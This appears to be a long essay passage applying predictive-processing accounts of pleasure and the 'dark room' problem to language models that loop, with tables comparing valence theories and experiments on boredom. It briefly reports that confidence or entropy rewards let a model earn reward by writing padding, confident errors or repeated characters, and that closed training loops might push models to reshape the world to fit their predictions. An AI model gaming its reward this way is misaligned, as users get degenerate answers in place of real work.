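Confidence rewards and hyperfitting both lower a model's entropy, but on text from different sources. In hyperfitting, people wrote every token, so the model can become certain only by learning to predict varied sentences. Under a confidence reward, the model writes the text itself, so it can also become certain by writing something easier to predict. Learning to predict the text corresponds to learning the coin's bias in the first section. Writing easier text corresponds to swapping the coin, and this is what produces a dark room.

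The second method does not always lead to degenerate answers, because confidence rewards compare only solutions that the model samples. If a model has learned to write sensible solutions, the more confident ones are often correct, and a page filled with one character almost never appears among the seven samples. The same limitation kept some SMiRL agents from finding the safe room in *HauntedHouse*. Here it protects the model, at least until training has made degenerate answers common enough to sample. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that collapsed under the entropy reward already produced many loops at the start.

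The penalty for drifting from the original model also offers some protection. Without it, Intuitor's 3-billion-parameter model solved 8.1% of the programming tasks, down from 9.3% before training. With a suitable penalty, it solved 15.3%. The penalty hardly affected its mathematics scores. The original model's probabilities work like the expectations of a person in a dark room, which have to resist revision.

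A language model is also in the kind of static environment that Berseth and colleagues warned about. Unlike a Tetris player, a model solving a mathematics problem receives only its own words after the question. The reward does not depend on whether those words answer the question, so easy, predictable text such as padding, a confident error or a single character can earn at least as much reward as a correct solution.

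## What prediction-based accounts of pleasure say about the room and the loop

Training a language model on its own confidence can make it write the same character over and over, with the entropy of its predictions close to zero. If pleasure consists in low prediction error, hardly any state could be better for such a model, and a person who had learned to predict a dark room perfectly would enjoy the room just as much. Few people believe either claim. Theorists who explain valence by prediction disagree about which quantity matters, and one of the first to defend the low-error view has since given it up.

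### Low prediction error

On the level account, valence is V = −E, where E is the amount of prediction error at a moment. Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2021), in *Affective experience in the predictive mind*, find an early form of this account in Sander Van de Cruys and Johan Wagemans's 2011 paper on the enjoyment of art, which treated prediction errors as always negative in valence. Some people outside universities also defend the idea, pointing out that familiar things tend to feel good and that people feel a loss when those things change.

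Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, cites some evidence for the view that pleasure comes from low prediction error. People and monkeys seem to react negatively at first, if only briefly, even to welcome surprises. He also quotes a patient whose epileptic seizures brought intense bliss and a feeling that everything around them was certain and inevitable. But the patient compared the seizures to a series of "a-ha!" moments, in which error falls, so the case also fits the view that pleasure comes from falling error.

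Fernandez Velasco and Loev object that every mental process involves some prediction error. If pleasantness is V = −E, where E is that error, life would always be unpleasant, and its best moments would only be less unpleasant than the rest. A defender can add a threshold θ and set V = θ − E, so that errors smaller than θ are pleasant and larger ones are unpleasant. But the defender then has to explain where the threshold comes from, which makes the account less simple.

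### Falling prediction error

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, proposed the rate account, which defines valence as

V = −dF/dt

where F is free energy and t is time. A state is pleasant while free energy falls, unpleasant while it rises and neutral while it stays constant. They state explicitly that a neutral state can have high or low surprise. Van de Cruys defends the same idea in terms of prediction error. A meal is more pleasant for a hungry person than for someone who has just eaten, because it removes a larger error.

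Joffily and Coricelli also use the second derivative, which measures whether the change is speeding up or slowing down, to tell emotions apart.

| Free energy | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Falls faster and faster | Hope |
| Falls more and more slowly | Happiness |
| Rises faster and faster | Fear |
| Rises more and more slowly | Unhappiness |
| Stops falling and starts to rise | Disappointment |
| Stops rising and starts to fall | Relief |
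| Stays constant | Surprise (neutral) |

Some of these labels seem strained. For instance, someone can dread an exam for a month without the dread getting any worse.

In their model, valence also regulates learning. Rising free energy suggests that the world has changed, so the agent gives more weight to new evidence. When free energy falls, it gives new evidence less weight. In a simulated environment that kept changing, this agent behaved like one that explicitly estimated how changeable the environment was. Fernandez Velasco and Loev note that it used fewer hidden states and parameters.

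Under this formula, the total valence over any period is the free energy at the start minus the free energy at the end, whatever happens in between. Suppose a puzzle raises someone's error from 1 bit to 5, and solving it brings the error back to 1. They get 4 units of displeasure followed by 4 units of pleasure, which add up to zero. Oddly, a life full of puzzles would then contain no more net pleasure than a life without any.

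Van de Cruys can avoid the conclusion that walking into a dark room is pleasant, because he thinks the brain compares prediction errors only within one domain. He takes the reason from the roboticists Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, who argue that a robot that compared errors across domains could earn a large reward by looking away from a leaf in the wind and staring at a white wall. If only changes within a domain count, turning to the wall brings no pleasure, and neither does walking into a dark room. Starting a new puzzle would not count as a rise in error either, so every solved puzzle would add some pleasure. But this account needs a way to determine where one domain ends and the next begins. Van de Cruys suggests that the division of the brain into specialised regions may provide one.

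A steady toothache is a harder case for the rate account. If the pain stays the same all afternoon, error doesn't change, so the afternoon should feel neutral. Van de Cruys says the body never comes to expect tissue damage. This explains why the error persists, but on his account a persistent error isn't unpleasant. The level account easily explains the toothache because it treats error itself as unpleasant.

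### Progress and expected progress

People reduce prediction error all the time, for example when they walk down a street, and usually feel little as a result. To explain this, Van de Cruys borrows an idea from the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, who argued in 1990 that people feel an emotion only when their progress towards a goal is faster or slower than expected. If r is the rate at which error falls and r* the rate the person expected, then

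V = r − r*

On this relative-rate account, someone who expects too much progress will feel bad most of the time, even if they progress quickly. *Losing Ourselves* (2020), a paper on depersonalisation and meditation, also compares actual with expected progress. The account can also explain the toothache if the body keeps expecting to recover.

Fernandez Velasco and Loev defend a different account, on which valence is the expected rate of error reduction, or V = r*. They start from the view, standard in predictive processing, that people are conscious only of the brain's predictions, not of its errors. Valence is conscious, and the actual rate of error reduction is not a prediction, so valence cannot be that rate. But the brain can predict the rate, and this prediction can be conscious. In their example, a listener used to a musical pattern hears it change, expects errors to increase and feels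 worse. The feeling improves as the listener becomes confident of grasping the new pattern.

These two accounts can disagree about the same moment. Suppose someone starts a crossword expecting quick progress and makes none for ten minutes. On the relative-rate account, the ten minutes are unpleasant. On the expected-rate account, they are pleasant while the person still expects progress, neutral once the person expects none, and unpleasant only if the person comes to expect growing errors. Fernandez Velasco and Loev can still explain why the person would stop, since slow progress may mean that faster progress is possible elsewhere.

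*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models valence within active inference, the theory behind expected free energy. The simulated agent infers its valence from the precision it expects of its own model for choosing actions, or roughly from how well it expects its plans to work. *Born to act* (2025) describes the associated quantity, "affective charge", as positive when the fall in error speeds up and negative when it slows down. This conflicts with Joffily and Coricelli, who define a slowing fall as happiness. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (2024) adds that the process works in a computer simulation but its neural mechanism is unknown.

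### Bodily predictions and goals

In another group of theories, from Anil Seth, Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, feelings arise when the brain predicts the body's internal signals and their causes, though there is no agreed formula for this. Fernandez Velasco and Loev think these theories explain well how feelings help to regulate the body, but not what makes a feeling good or bad. People can feel their heartbeat or breathing without finding it pleasant or unpleasant. Patients with Cotard syndrome, who may believe that they are dead, lose their emotions but keep their bodily sensations. Pleasure in music is also hard to explain, and the philosopher Jennifer Corns questions whether the body has any mechanism that monitors its level of something like a Chopin cello sonata.

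The obvious repair is to count a feeling as positive if the brain predicts that the body will stay within healthy limits, and negative if it predicts that it won't. But in these theories predictions also control the body, so predicting poor health would help cause it, as in Sun and Firestone's example of a drinker who expects to drink heavily that evening.

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, ties valence to goals. He holds that it is identical to goal-relative prediction error, the signed difference between what happened and what the system was trying to achieve. A windfall is very surprising and good. A penalty that someone fully expects is not surprising at all, but it is bad because it frustrates a goal. His examples of such signals include the temporal-difference error, which reinforcement learning uses to adjust behaviour:

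δ = R + γW(s′) − W(s)

R is the reward just received, W(s) is the value the system expected from the old situation, W(s′) is the value it expects from the new one, and γ discounts future rewards.

This formula doesn't fit the expected penalty. Suppose a driver knows that a fine of 100 is due on Monday. Before the payment, W(s) is −100. The payment makes R = −100 and nothing more is due, so W(s′) = 0 and δ = 0. By the formula, the driver should feel nothing on Monday. To explain why the payment is unpleasant, Berg has to compare it directly with the driver's goal of keeping the money, and that comparison is a different quantity from δ. The difference matters for anyone who correctly expects to stay in a room they want to leave.

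In support, Berg cites a study of over 18,000 participants in which momentary happiness depended on how recent rewards compared with expectations. Cool water also feels pleasant to someone who is overheated and unpleasant to someone who is chilled. These findings show that goals and expectations influence human feelings, but they do not establish his stronger claim that signed errors which drive learning are feelings wherever they occur. He argues for that claim mainly by asking what a signal could lack if it marks an outcome as bad and makes the system avoid it. But an engineer can use signed errors to fit a straight line to data, and few people would think the program that does this feels anything. Berg may not find the idea absurd, since he accepts minimal consciousness in simple reinforcement-learning programs.

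### What follows for a person in the room

In the earlier example, entering the dark room raises a person's average surprisal from 0.47 bits to 3.29. After some hours, the person may still expect light or may have learned to expect darkness. Learning to expect darkness lowers the average to 0.08 bits. The table measures error as surprisal and leaves out hunger and other bodily needs.

| Account | On entering | Later, still expecting light | Later, expecting darkness |
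|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Unpleasant | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
| Rate | Unpleasant | Neutral | Pleasant while learning, then neutral |
| Relative rate | Unpleasant, unless the person expected worse | Unpleasant if the person expected progress | Unpleasant if the person expected further progress |
| Expected rate | Depends on the forecast | Neutral if the person expects no change | Neutral if the person expects no change |

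The usual objection, that the level account makes a dark room blissful, therefore holds only for someone who has learned to expect darkness. A defender can say that people never fully learn this, because some of their expectations of light, movement and company are fixed. On this view the room stays unpleasant, as most people would suppose. But the same defence implies that a cave beetle finds life in its cave delightful, and it still needs independent evidence of which expectations are fixed.

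The rate account has the opposite weakness. A person who goes on expecting light for a week has a large but constant prediction error, so on this account the week feels neutral. In Van de Cruys's version, even the first minute may feel neutral, because the street and the room could count as separate domains. He relies instead on expected progress, because an agent that expects its error to keep falling will never be satisfied with a situation that doesn't change.

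This explains why the room is unpleasant at first, but perhaps not why it stays unpleasant. Van de Cruys thinks people may learn and adjust the rate of progress they expect based on experience, which keeps their emotions within a certain range. After a year without progress, the person should expect none and feel neutral. He also says genes may influence the expected rate. If genes set a minimum, the room stays unpleasant, but then the account depends on an expectation that doesn't change with evidence, like the precise bodily predictions in the reply to Sun and Firestone.

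According to *Born to act*, an agent is more confident in its plans when their average expected free energy is lower. While the agent in the dark room doesn't know whether there is snow or grass outside, its two plans average 1.15 nats, weighted by how likely it is to choose each. Once it knows, both plans score 1.61, so it is less confident when it has nothing left to learn, which looks a little like boredom. But if it preferred darkness with a probability of 0.5, staying would score 0.69, and the agent would be confident and presumably content.

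The last two kinds of theory have different implications for the Homeostatic Room, which supplies whatever the body needs. If valence depends only on bodily predictions, the room should at least not be unpleasant. On Berg's account, it is unpleasant for someone who wants to see a friend, even if they know they won't see the friend. But this is true only if valence depends on how the situation compares with the person's goal. Under the temporal-difference formula, they would feel bad when they learned they had to stay, and neutral afterward.

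### Experiments with quiet rooms and boring films

Some short experiments bear on these verdicts, though no psychologist has kept volunteers in a Homeostatic Room for a year. In *Just Think* (2014), Timothy Wilson, David Reinhard and colleagues left people alone with their thoughts for 6 to 15 minutes. In the best-known of their studies, participants first tried a mild electric shock and rated it, then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered the same shock. Excluding one man who shocked himself 190 times, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women who had said they would pay to avoid the shock gave it to themselves at least once.

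Kieran Fox, Evan Thompson and colleagues replied in *Is Thinking Really Aversive?* (2014) that the participants' ratings didn't support such a gloomy reading. The average rating was near the middle of the scale, and in the first studies about half the participants rated their enjoyment above the midpoint. Participants may also have shocked themselves for other reasons, such as curiosity. Most who pressed the button did so only a few times, which fits curiosity better than a desperate wish to escape. The experiment's room is also a poor model of a dark room, since people's thoughts keep changing even when their surroundings don't.

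Experiments on boredom are closer to the question. In *Eating and Inflicting Pain out of Boredom* (2015), by Remco Havermans, Linda Vancleef and colleagues, thirty people watched a documentary for an hour and, on another occasion, a short film clip repeated for an hour. They could eat sweets both times, and ate more during the repeated clip. In a second experiment, another thirty people could give themselves electric shocks, and did so more readily while watching the repeated clip. Havermans and colleagues conclude that people mainly wanted to escape the monotony, because a desire for treats would not explain the shocks.

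After a few showings, a viewer can predict nearly everything in the fragment. On the level account, the fragment should then become more and more pleasant, and nobody should want a shock. A defender can say that viewers also expect variety, so the repetition violates a general expectation while meeting the detailed ones. That is possible, but the expectation of variety would have to be strong to outweigh an hour of accurate detailed predictions.

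The rate account does a little better, since it predicts that the fragment becomes neutral once viewers know it. But it still gives them no reason to seek pain. A shock raises error, which then falls back to its earlier level, so the shock brings no net pleasure. The relative-rate account fits the result best, because viewers who expect an hour's film to offer something new keep getting less than they expected. This explanation can be tested by telling some viewers in advance that they will see one fragment for an hour. They should find it less unpleasant than viewers who expect a film, although both groups' surprisal on each showing would soon be the same.

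Van de Cruys collects other findings that also suggest pleasure comes from falling prediction error rather than low error. In the Stroop task, people name a word's ink colour, which is harder when the word "red" is printed in blue. Schouppe and colleagues found that people react negatively to these conflicting words, but react more positively after solving them than after solving easy ones. Rats prefer maze arms whose wall patterns are slightly more complex than those they liked before. Children of 18 months attend longer to a grammar they can learn than to one they can't. Van de Cruys suggests that toddlers who ask for the same bedtime story night after night are still learning it, so their requests need not show a taste for low error.

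### What follows for a repeated sentence

Suppose a model repeats a sentence and the probability of one of its tokens rises with each copy. The numbers in the table are invented but follow the pattern Xu and colleagues measured, in which probability rises rapidly and then levels off. The level column uses an assumed threshold of 1 bit, and the relative-rate column uses an assumed expected fall in surprisal of 0.5 bits per copy. Positive values represent pleasure.

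| Copy | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Level | Rate | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.74 | −0.74 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

On the level account, the loop becomes more pleasant until the fourth copy and then stays equally pleasant until it ends. On the rate account, the second copy is the most pleasant and the fifth is neutral. Joffily and Coricelli would call copies 2 to 4 happiness, because surprisal falls more and more slowly. Affective charge, as *Born to act* describes it, would be negative over much of the same stretch for the same reason. On the relative-rate account, the loop becomes unpleasant at the fourth copy.

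Only the rate column follows from the token probabilities alone. The level column also depends on the threshold, and without it even the best copy is slightly unpleasant, at −0.04. The relative-rate column depends on the expected fall of 0.5 bits. If the expected fall were zero, it would be the same as the rate column. The expected-rate account has no column because a language model outputs probabilities for the next token, not a forecast of how its errors will change.

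A defender could try to construct such a forecast. Fernandez Velasco and Loev cite Perrykkad and Hohwy's argument that a creature with expectations about precision implicitly has expectations about how quickly its errors will fall. A language model's nearest equivalent may be the entropy of its next-token distribution, which is the surprisal it would expect if its own probabilities were right. In the fifth copy, if the repeated token has a probability of 97% and a single alternative has the other 3%, the entropy is 0.19 bits and the repeated token's surprisal is only 0.04 bits. Because the surprisal is lower than expected, the loop would be mildly pleasant forever. Greedy decoding could never do worse than expected by this measure, because the most probable token never has more than the average surprisal. With sampling, the differences would average out to zero.

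The result for the fifth copy is therefore −0.50 or +0.15, depending on the choice of expectation, and the probabilities don't show which choice is right, if either is. Entropy is also the expected size of an error, not its expected rate of change. To apply these accounts, a researcher would have to find a signal inside the model that tracks expected progress and show that the model uses it.

Defining error relative to a goal raises a similar difficulty. The loop is a failure if the model's goal is to write like a person, and usually a failure if the goal is to answer a user's question, but it is a success if the goal is to write text the model finds predictable. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting human text, but during generation there is no human text to compare with its output. Whether a model has goals of its own is a separate question.

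Confidence training is an exception, because it has an explicit goal. In a collapse like the one Zhao and colleagues saw under the entropy reward, the first loops score above average and produce a positive error signal. Once all solutions are loops with the same score, the signal is zero. If Berg is right that such signals are feelings, the first loops were pleasant for the model and the later ones neutral, even though the training had ruined the model.

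Berg also restricts feelings to systems that learn. A thermostat compares the temperature with a set value but never changes its rule, so he thinks it feels nothing. The same would apply to a language model whose parameters no longer change. He makes a possible exception for in-context learning, because the model still adapts its behaviour. The self-reinforcement effect might count as a crude case of in-context learning, since each copy of the sentence changes the model's predictions. But somebody would still need to show that an error signal that can be positive or negative drives the change.

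### Whether the loop refutes the level account

One might object that a language model stuck on one sentence is obviously not enjoying itself, so any account that implies it is must be false. Someone might think this is obvious either because they believe language models feel nothing or because they believe such repetition is unpleasant.

If the objection is that language models feel nothing, a defender can limit the account to creatures that have feelings. Low error would then determine how pleasant those creatures' states are, without implying that anything else has feelings. Most defenders can give this reply, but not all. Van de Cruys writes that valence is not something added to the error dynamics but "is those dynamics". If he means this literally, any system with the same dynamics has valence, and he can't exclude a language model without adding a further condition. Berg's further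 condition is learning, and the bodily theories have another.

The idea that repetition is unpleasant comes from human boredom. The defender can reply that humans have expectations a language model may lack, and that the model might enjoy what would torment us. This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim very hard to check. Asking the model is of little use, because it learned to talk about boredom from people who had felt it. Berg proposes a better test. If researchers could find the signal for goal-relative error inside a model and reverse its sign, then on his account the model's learning and its reports about its experience should both reverse. If either did not, that would count against him. To run the same test on the level account, researchers would first have to establish what in the model functions as prediction error.

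The defender can also deny that surprisal is the right measure. Prediction error in a brain is a mismatch between a prediction and a signal from outside. When a model loops, the decoder supplies a token to which the model gave high probability, so no independent signal can contradict the prediction. Ordinary generation also doesn't require computing the chosen token's surprisal. On this reply, the loop has no prediction error of the relevant kind, high or low, and the accounts do not apply to it. But the reply also weakens the defender's claim that a person in a dark room is in a good state when their predictions come true, at least to the extent that the person chose the room to make them true.

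An account on which the loop is pleasant also implies that leaving it is unpleasant. Suppose that after the fifth copy, sampling picks a token with a probability of 0.03. Surprisal jumps from 0.04 to 5.06 bits, which is unpleasant on both the level and the rate account, and Joffily and Coricelli's nearest label would be fear or unhappiness. If the model then finishes a sensible answer, defenders of the level account would have to say that leaving the loop made things worse for the model, at least for a moment, and that the rest of the answer was never as pleasant as the loop.

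There is evidence on the same comparison in people. Viewers of a repeated film fragment, who already know what comes next, choose to give themselves electric shocks more often than viewers of a documentary do. The shocks are painful and less predictable than the film. This is stronger evidence against the level account as a theory of human pleasure than the loop is, because people can act on their boredom and report it.

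## How far a repeating language model resembles the person in the dark room

The viewers who gave themselves shocks during a repeated film clip knew what was coming next and decided what to do about it. When a language model writes, one program predicts the next token and another chooses it. This complicates every comparison between a looping model and a person in a dark room, because it is not obvious whose surprise is low or what keeps it low.

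### What minimises surprise

The decoder, which picks the tokens, is a short piece of code outside the network. The network computes the same probabilities for a given context whichever rule the decoder follows. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects the network only by changing the text it receives as context.

The decoder looks more like the person in the dark room, since greedy decoding takes the least surprising token at every step. But it also does this in fluent text, for example when it continues "The tea is" with "hot". The models that Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted even wrote fairly varied passages under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding produces a loop only if the network also ranks a repeat first.

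Greedy decoding also picks the most probable next token regardless of what follows. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "A" a probability of 0.4 as the first word of a reply. The most probable second word has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces two words with a joint surprisal of 2.47 bits, although the best pair starting with "A" has only 1.47 bits. A person who goes to a dark room for its predictability accepts a surprising walk to get there. Greedy decoding never picks a less probable token to make later ones more predictable, so it can't steer toward a loop. It enters one only if every token on the way is the most probable at its step.

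Replacing greedy decoding with sampling shows how much of the tendency to repeat lies in the network. Mahaut and Franzon took openings from which Pythia had looped under greedy decoding and continued them with nucleus sampling. At thresholds below 0.5, nearly all the continuations still contained a repetition, but the repeated words were different. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity to the greedy loops was below 0.5, and below 0.25 for natural openings. The test favours finding repetition, because Mahaut and Franzon had selected the openings for looping and counted even a single repetition.

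Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling reduces repetition in two ways. It sometimes picks a token other than the one that would continue a copy, and it produces less probable sentences in the first place, which the network is less likely to repeat. The second effect works through the network's probabilities, so a loop depends on both the network and the program that chooses the tokens.

A correction to the paper by Pipis and colleagues revises the figures from their puzzle. In the version where the choice among five paths in the training walks is random, the trained network reached the goal in 44% of attempts under greedy decoding and in about 99% at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1, its answers were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 against 29.9). In this version, greedy decoding turned small errors into loops, and changing the decoder was enough to remove the loops.

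In the version with a hard step, a higher temperature helped less, because no decoder could make up for what the network had not learned. At a temperature of 1, the network reached the goal in 72% of attempts, and its answers averaged 67.4 in length, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

The corrected paper also reports evidence about the source of the errors. On consecutive visits to the junction, the network's first-ranked path was the same in 80% of cases, and its second-ranked path was the same in 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path, so the network's preferences persist for reasons other than copying the decoder's earlier choices.

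The network and the decoder could be treated as one system, since a brain has parts too, and that system does keep its surprisal low, one token at a time. But a user can replace the decoder by changing one setting, without changing the network's expectations, whereas in the free-energy theory a single quantity is supposed to shape both expectations and actions. The closest match among language models is a network trained on its own certainty, because that training changes the network itself, and the model keeps writing predictable text even when the decoder samples.

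### A cave animal or an animal outside its niche

According to the model-relative reply to the dark-room problem, a place is surprising only relative to a generative model, so the relevant entropy is H(s|m), not H(s). We can read a language model's expectations directly from the probabilities it assigns. Only 0.02% of consecutive sentences in the Wikipedia training text were repeats, so a network that has learned this should at first assign a low probability to a repeated sentence, much as a person would to a dark street at noon.

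The expectation then changes with the text. For the reader in the earlier example, who knows that one document in a million repeats a single sentence forever, the first repeat has a surprisal of 12.3 bits, the second 7.6 bits and the third 0.06 bits. Ten repeats add up to about 20 bits. This reader is like a person who gets used to the dark. A reader who gave every repeat a probability of 0.02%, like a person who goes on expecting light, would get 12.3 bits from each and 123 bits from all ten.

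In the dialogue by Friston, Thornton and Clark, Friston points out that an agent can compare its surprise under different models and choose the best one. He offers this as a way for the spectator at the empty football ground to escape a circular explanation. The reader does the same thing when it switches from "ordinary document" to "repetitive document". But if a program used the reader's probabilities to generate its own text, the switch would keep it repeating, because each copy would make the next one almost certain. So the reply that keeps the theory from predicting that people will stay in dark rooms also implies that a program with easily revised expectations may well stay in a loop.

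A looping model expects further repeats, much as the cave beetle expects darkness and so has no reason to leave it. But Friston's condition for a creature at home in a dark room is that evolution or development has optimised it "to predict and inhabit" such a place. Pretraining optimises a network to predict but not to inhabit its own output, because teacher forcing always supplies human text as context. The beetle's ancestors survived in caves, whereas no comparable process has tested whether a network does well by acting on its expectation of further repeats.

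An animal outside its niche therefore seems the better comparison for an ordinary pretrained model. Copying from the context is useful in the text the network learned from, where names and phrases recur, but it goes wrong when the context consists of the network's own sentences. An animal in unfamiliar surroundings usually meets many surprises, though, while the looping model's predictions come true because the decoder chooses each next token from them.

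Friston argues that dark-room agents exist only if some creature can survive indefinitely in a dark room. Survival doesn't constrain a language model in this way, because a loop doesn't harm the network, and the text simply runs to its length limit. Any selection comes from developers, who discard or retrain models that loop too often. Training can also change the model's predictions, as Xu and colleagues did when they taught a model to lower the probability of each further copy.

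### Whether the other replies carry over

A person in the dark room could revise their expectations instead of leaving, so model-relative surprise alone doesn't explain why they would leave. Friston's defenders therefore also appeal to curiosity and to needs that are hard to revise.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that minimising free energy gives an agent accurate beliefs and, if the agent has preferences, also brings it into situations it prefers. The paper's example of an agent without preferences is a participant in a laboratory task who judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting and doesn't care about the direction. A network in pretraining is like this participant. It has to predict the next token correctly, and one token is better than another only if it is the one that comes next.

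Lundh (2026), reviewing the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston, quotes their requirement that an agent's generative model "cannot simply mimic external dynamics". The model must also specify the conditions in which the agent can go on existing; for a fish, these include being in water. Pretraining, by contrast, trains a network to mimic the statistics of text.

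Human text is full of people's needs, and a network that continues a story about a hungry traveller will probably have the traveller look for food. But this is a prediction about a character, and it changes when the text changes. Once a loop has filled the context with copies of one sentence about a lunar crater, the context contains no hungry traveller whose actions the network could predict.

Later training offers a better candidate for a preferred outcome. A model trained to answer questions tends to finish its answer regardless of the particular story, which works somewhat like a preferred outcome. Consistent with this, Pipis and colleagues found little looping in ordinary chat models. The difference could also come from cleaner training data, however, and chat models still loop in some conditions. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms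 and future embodied AI*, think it matters whether goals come before or after learning. Organisms have needs and goals from the outset and learn about the world while meeting them, whereas developers of current AI systems typically add goals after the system has learned to predict.

Lundh quotes Friston and co-authors as saying that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because doing so resolves uncertainty. Expected free energy accounts for this curiosity by favoring plans that resolve uncertainty, whereas ordinary text generation does not favor tokens for what they might reveal. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a brain system, involving the chemical messenger noradrenaline, that estimates how informative the surroundings are and adjusts exploration to match. They think that generative AI would need an explicit estimate of its own uncertainty before it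 could seek out informative experience.

### What rewards and tools change

Reinforcement learning can add some of what pretraining leaves out. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes how developers treat each token a language model generates as an action and reward the model for good results. The model's probabilities then reflect which words led to reward as well as how people write. They combine a forecast with a preference, like the optimistic predictions that are supposed to make a hungry person look for food. In this respect, a model trained with rewards is closer to the person than one that has only been pretrained.

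Tools let a model receive text that it didn't write. A model that can search the web has something like a light switch, but it still needs an incentive to use it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes early search agents that developers rewarded only for a correct final answer in the right format. Such rewards are often too sparse to guide a long search. One later method, StepSearch, also scores each search for the information it adds and penalises redundant ones. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that branches an agent's attempts like a tree and uses a fixed budget mostly to extend the informative branches.

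A simple rule of this type appears in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026). Here s is the set of observations the agent has collected so far, I(s) = log |s| measures its information, and ΔI is the change that a new observation brings:

r = −γ if ΔI ≤ 0, and r = 0 otherwise

Suppose an agent has seen three different search results. A fourth different result raises I from 1.10 to 1.39 nats, and the rule leaves the reward unchanged. If the search instead returns one of the earlier three, I stays at 1.10 and the rule subtracts γ from the reward. An agent in an unchanging dark room would receive this penalty at every step from the second on.

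The rule has gaps that matter for the comparison. It compares observations as strings of characters, so a web page that displays the current time counts as new on every visit, much as static does for an agent rewarded for surprise. It also applies only to observations, so the model can repeat a sentence in its own chain of thought without penalty. The program applies the penalty during training, after the action, whereas the simulated agent in the snow example works out before each choice what it could learn. Training leaves the network with a tendency to avoid repeated observations, and only tests can show whether that tendency holds in unfamiliar tasks.

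*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) came close to putting language models in a Homeostatic Room. It ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI in continuous cycles without a task. The last message of each cycle became a private note to the model at the start of the next, and the agents had a lasting memory and could write to the operator. The instructions weaken this as a test of whether a model with nothing to do falls into repetition, because they describe the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and tell it that it must choose what to explore. A model that explores may just be following them. Running the same models without those lines would help distinguish following instructions from anything like curiosity.

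### Whether a model perceives what it writes

A person in a dark room can act and then sense the result. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models fit the theory of active inference except for this connection. Training corresponds to perception, since the network receives text and adjusts itself to reduce its error. Producing text corresponds to action, since each token is a tiny action that can affect the world, for example when users carry out a plan the model wrote or when its text ends up on web pages. But developers train a new generation of models only about once a year, and the effects of a model's words mostly don't reach the next generation.

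Kulveit and colleagues foresee three ways for the loop between a model's outputs and its training to close, each tighter than the one before. A model's published text can enter its successor's training data, developers can train a model further on its own conversations, or a model can learn continuously from its outputs and users' responses. The researchers predict that a closed loop would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended to make them more like agents.

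The dark room could develop over generations of models. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that if repetitive text from one model entered the training data of the next, the next model would write more repetitive text. If this continued, the text available for training would become easier to predict.

This would be drift rather than pursuit, because pretraining does not reward a network for making its text easy to predict. Kulveit and colleagues add the condition that successive models must be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another.

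Within a single text, a model's output is already tightly connected to its input, because every token it produces becomes part of that input. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. They also compare the training data to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to another year, place and speaker. A network trained this way has to work out from the context what kind of text it is in, so repeated passages in the context strongly influence its predictions. A writer who knew they had produced the repetitions themselves would learn nothing about the document from them.

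According to Pezzulo and colleagues, an animal's brain sends a copy of each motor command, or of its predicted effects, to the sensory systems. These then weaken the sensations the animal has caused itself, so that those with outside causes stand out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that language models might also benefit from a distinction between their own text and the user's. Chat models already receive markers that show whose turn it is, yet reasoning models loop inside their own turn, so markers alone don't seem to be enough.

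Researchers disagree about how deeply organisms and language models differ. Pezzulo and others argued that living things understand the world because they learn about it by acting in it. Kulveit and colleagues replied that language models differ from living things in this respect by degree, and that the difference may mostly disappear. In 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues still described AI training as largely passive, but said it is unclear which features of biological learning are essential. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that mainstream AI treats perception as a stage before action.

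Agents with tools have closed part of the gap since 2023. Each search returns a result that depends on the query, often within seconds, although the network's parameters usually stay fixed during the task. Kulveit and colleagues had already counted web search as a minimal version of the closed loop. The person in the dark room will see a light if somebody switches it on, but when a model without tools is repeating a sentence, only a random draw by its own decoder can surprise it until the text ends or a user steps in.

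The missing connection also matters to whether a repeating model could feel anything. Training computes an explicit error signal, but generation does not. *Predictive Processing: Conscious when Training*, a forum post, concludes that if language models were conscious at all, they would be conscious only during training, when rewards might feel good or bad. On this view, a chatbot that repeats a sentence feels nothing, and the person in the dark room is more like a model that is collapsing under a reward for certainty. This conclusion depends on counting only lasting changes to the network as error reduction. In predictive processing, someone who revises a guess about a cabin stove also reduces prediction error, and a model's predictions change with its context in a somewhat similar way.

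### The cases side by side

In the table, "needs" means any fixed preference or drive other than predictability. The objectives listed for the person and the beetle are the ones they have according to the free-energy theory.

| Case | Objective | What chooses | Needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a dark room | Low surprise | The person | Food, warmth, company, interests | Leaves |
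| Person in the Homeostatic Room | Low surprise | The person | Bodily needs met, interests unmet | Probably leaves in the end |
| Cave beetle | Low surprise | The beetle | Met in the cave | Stays |
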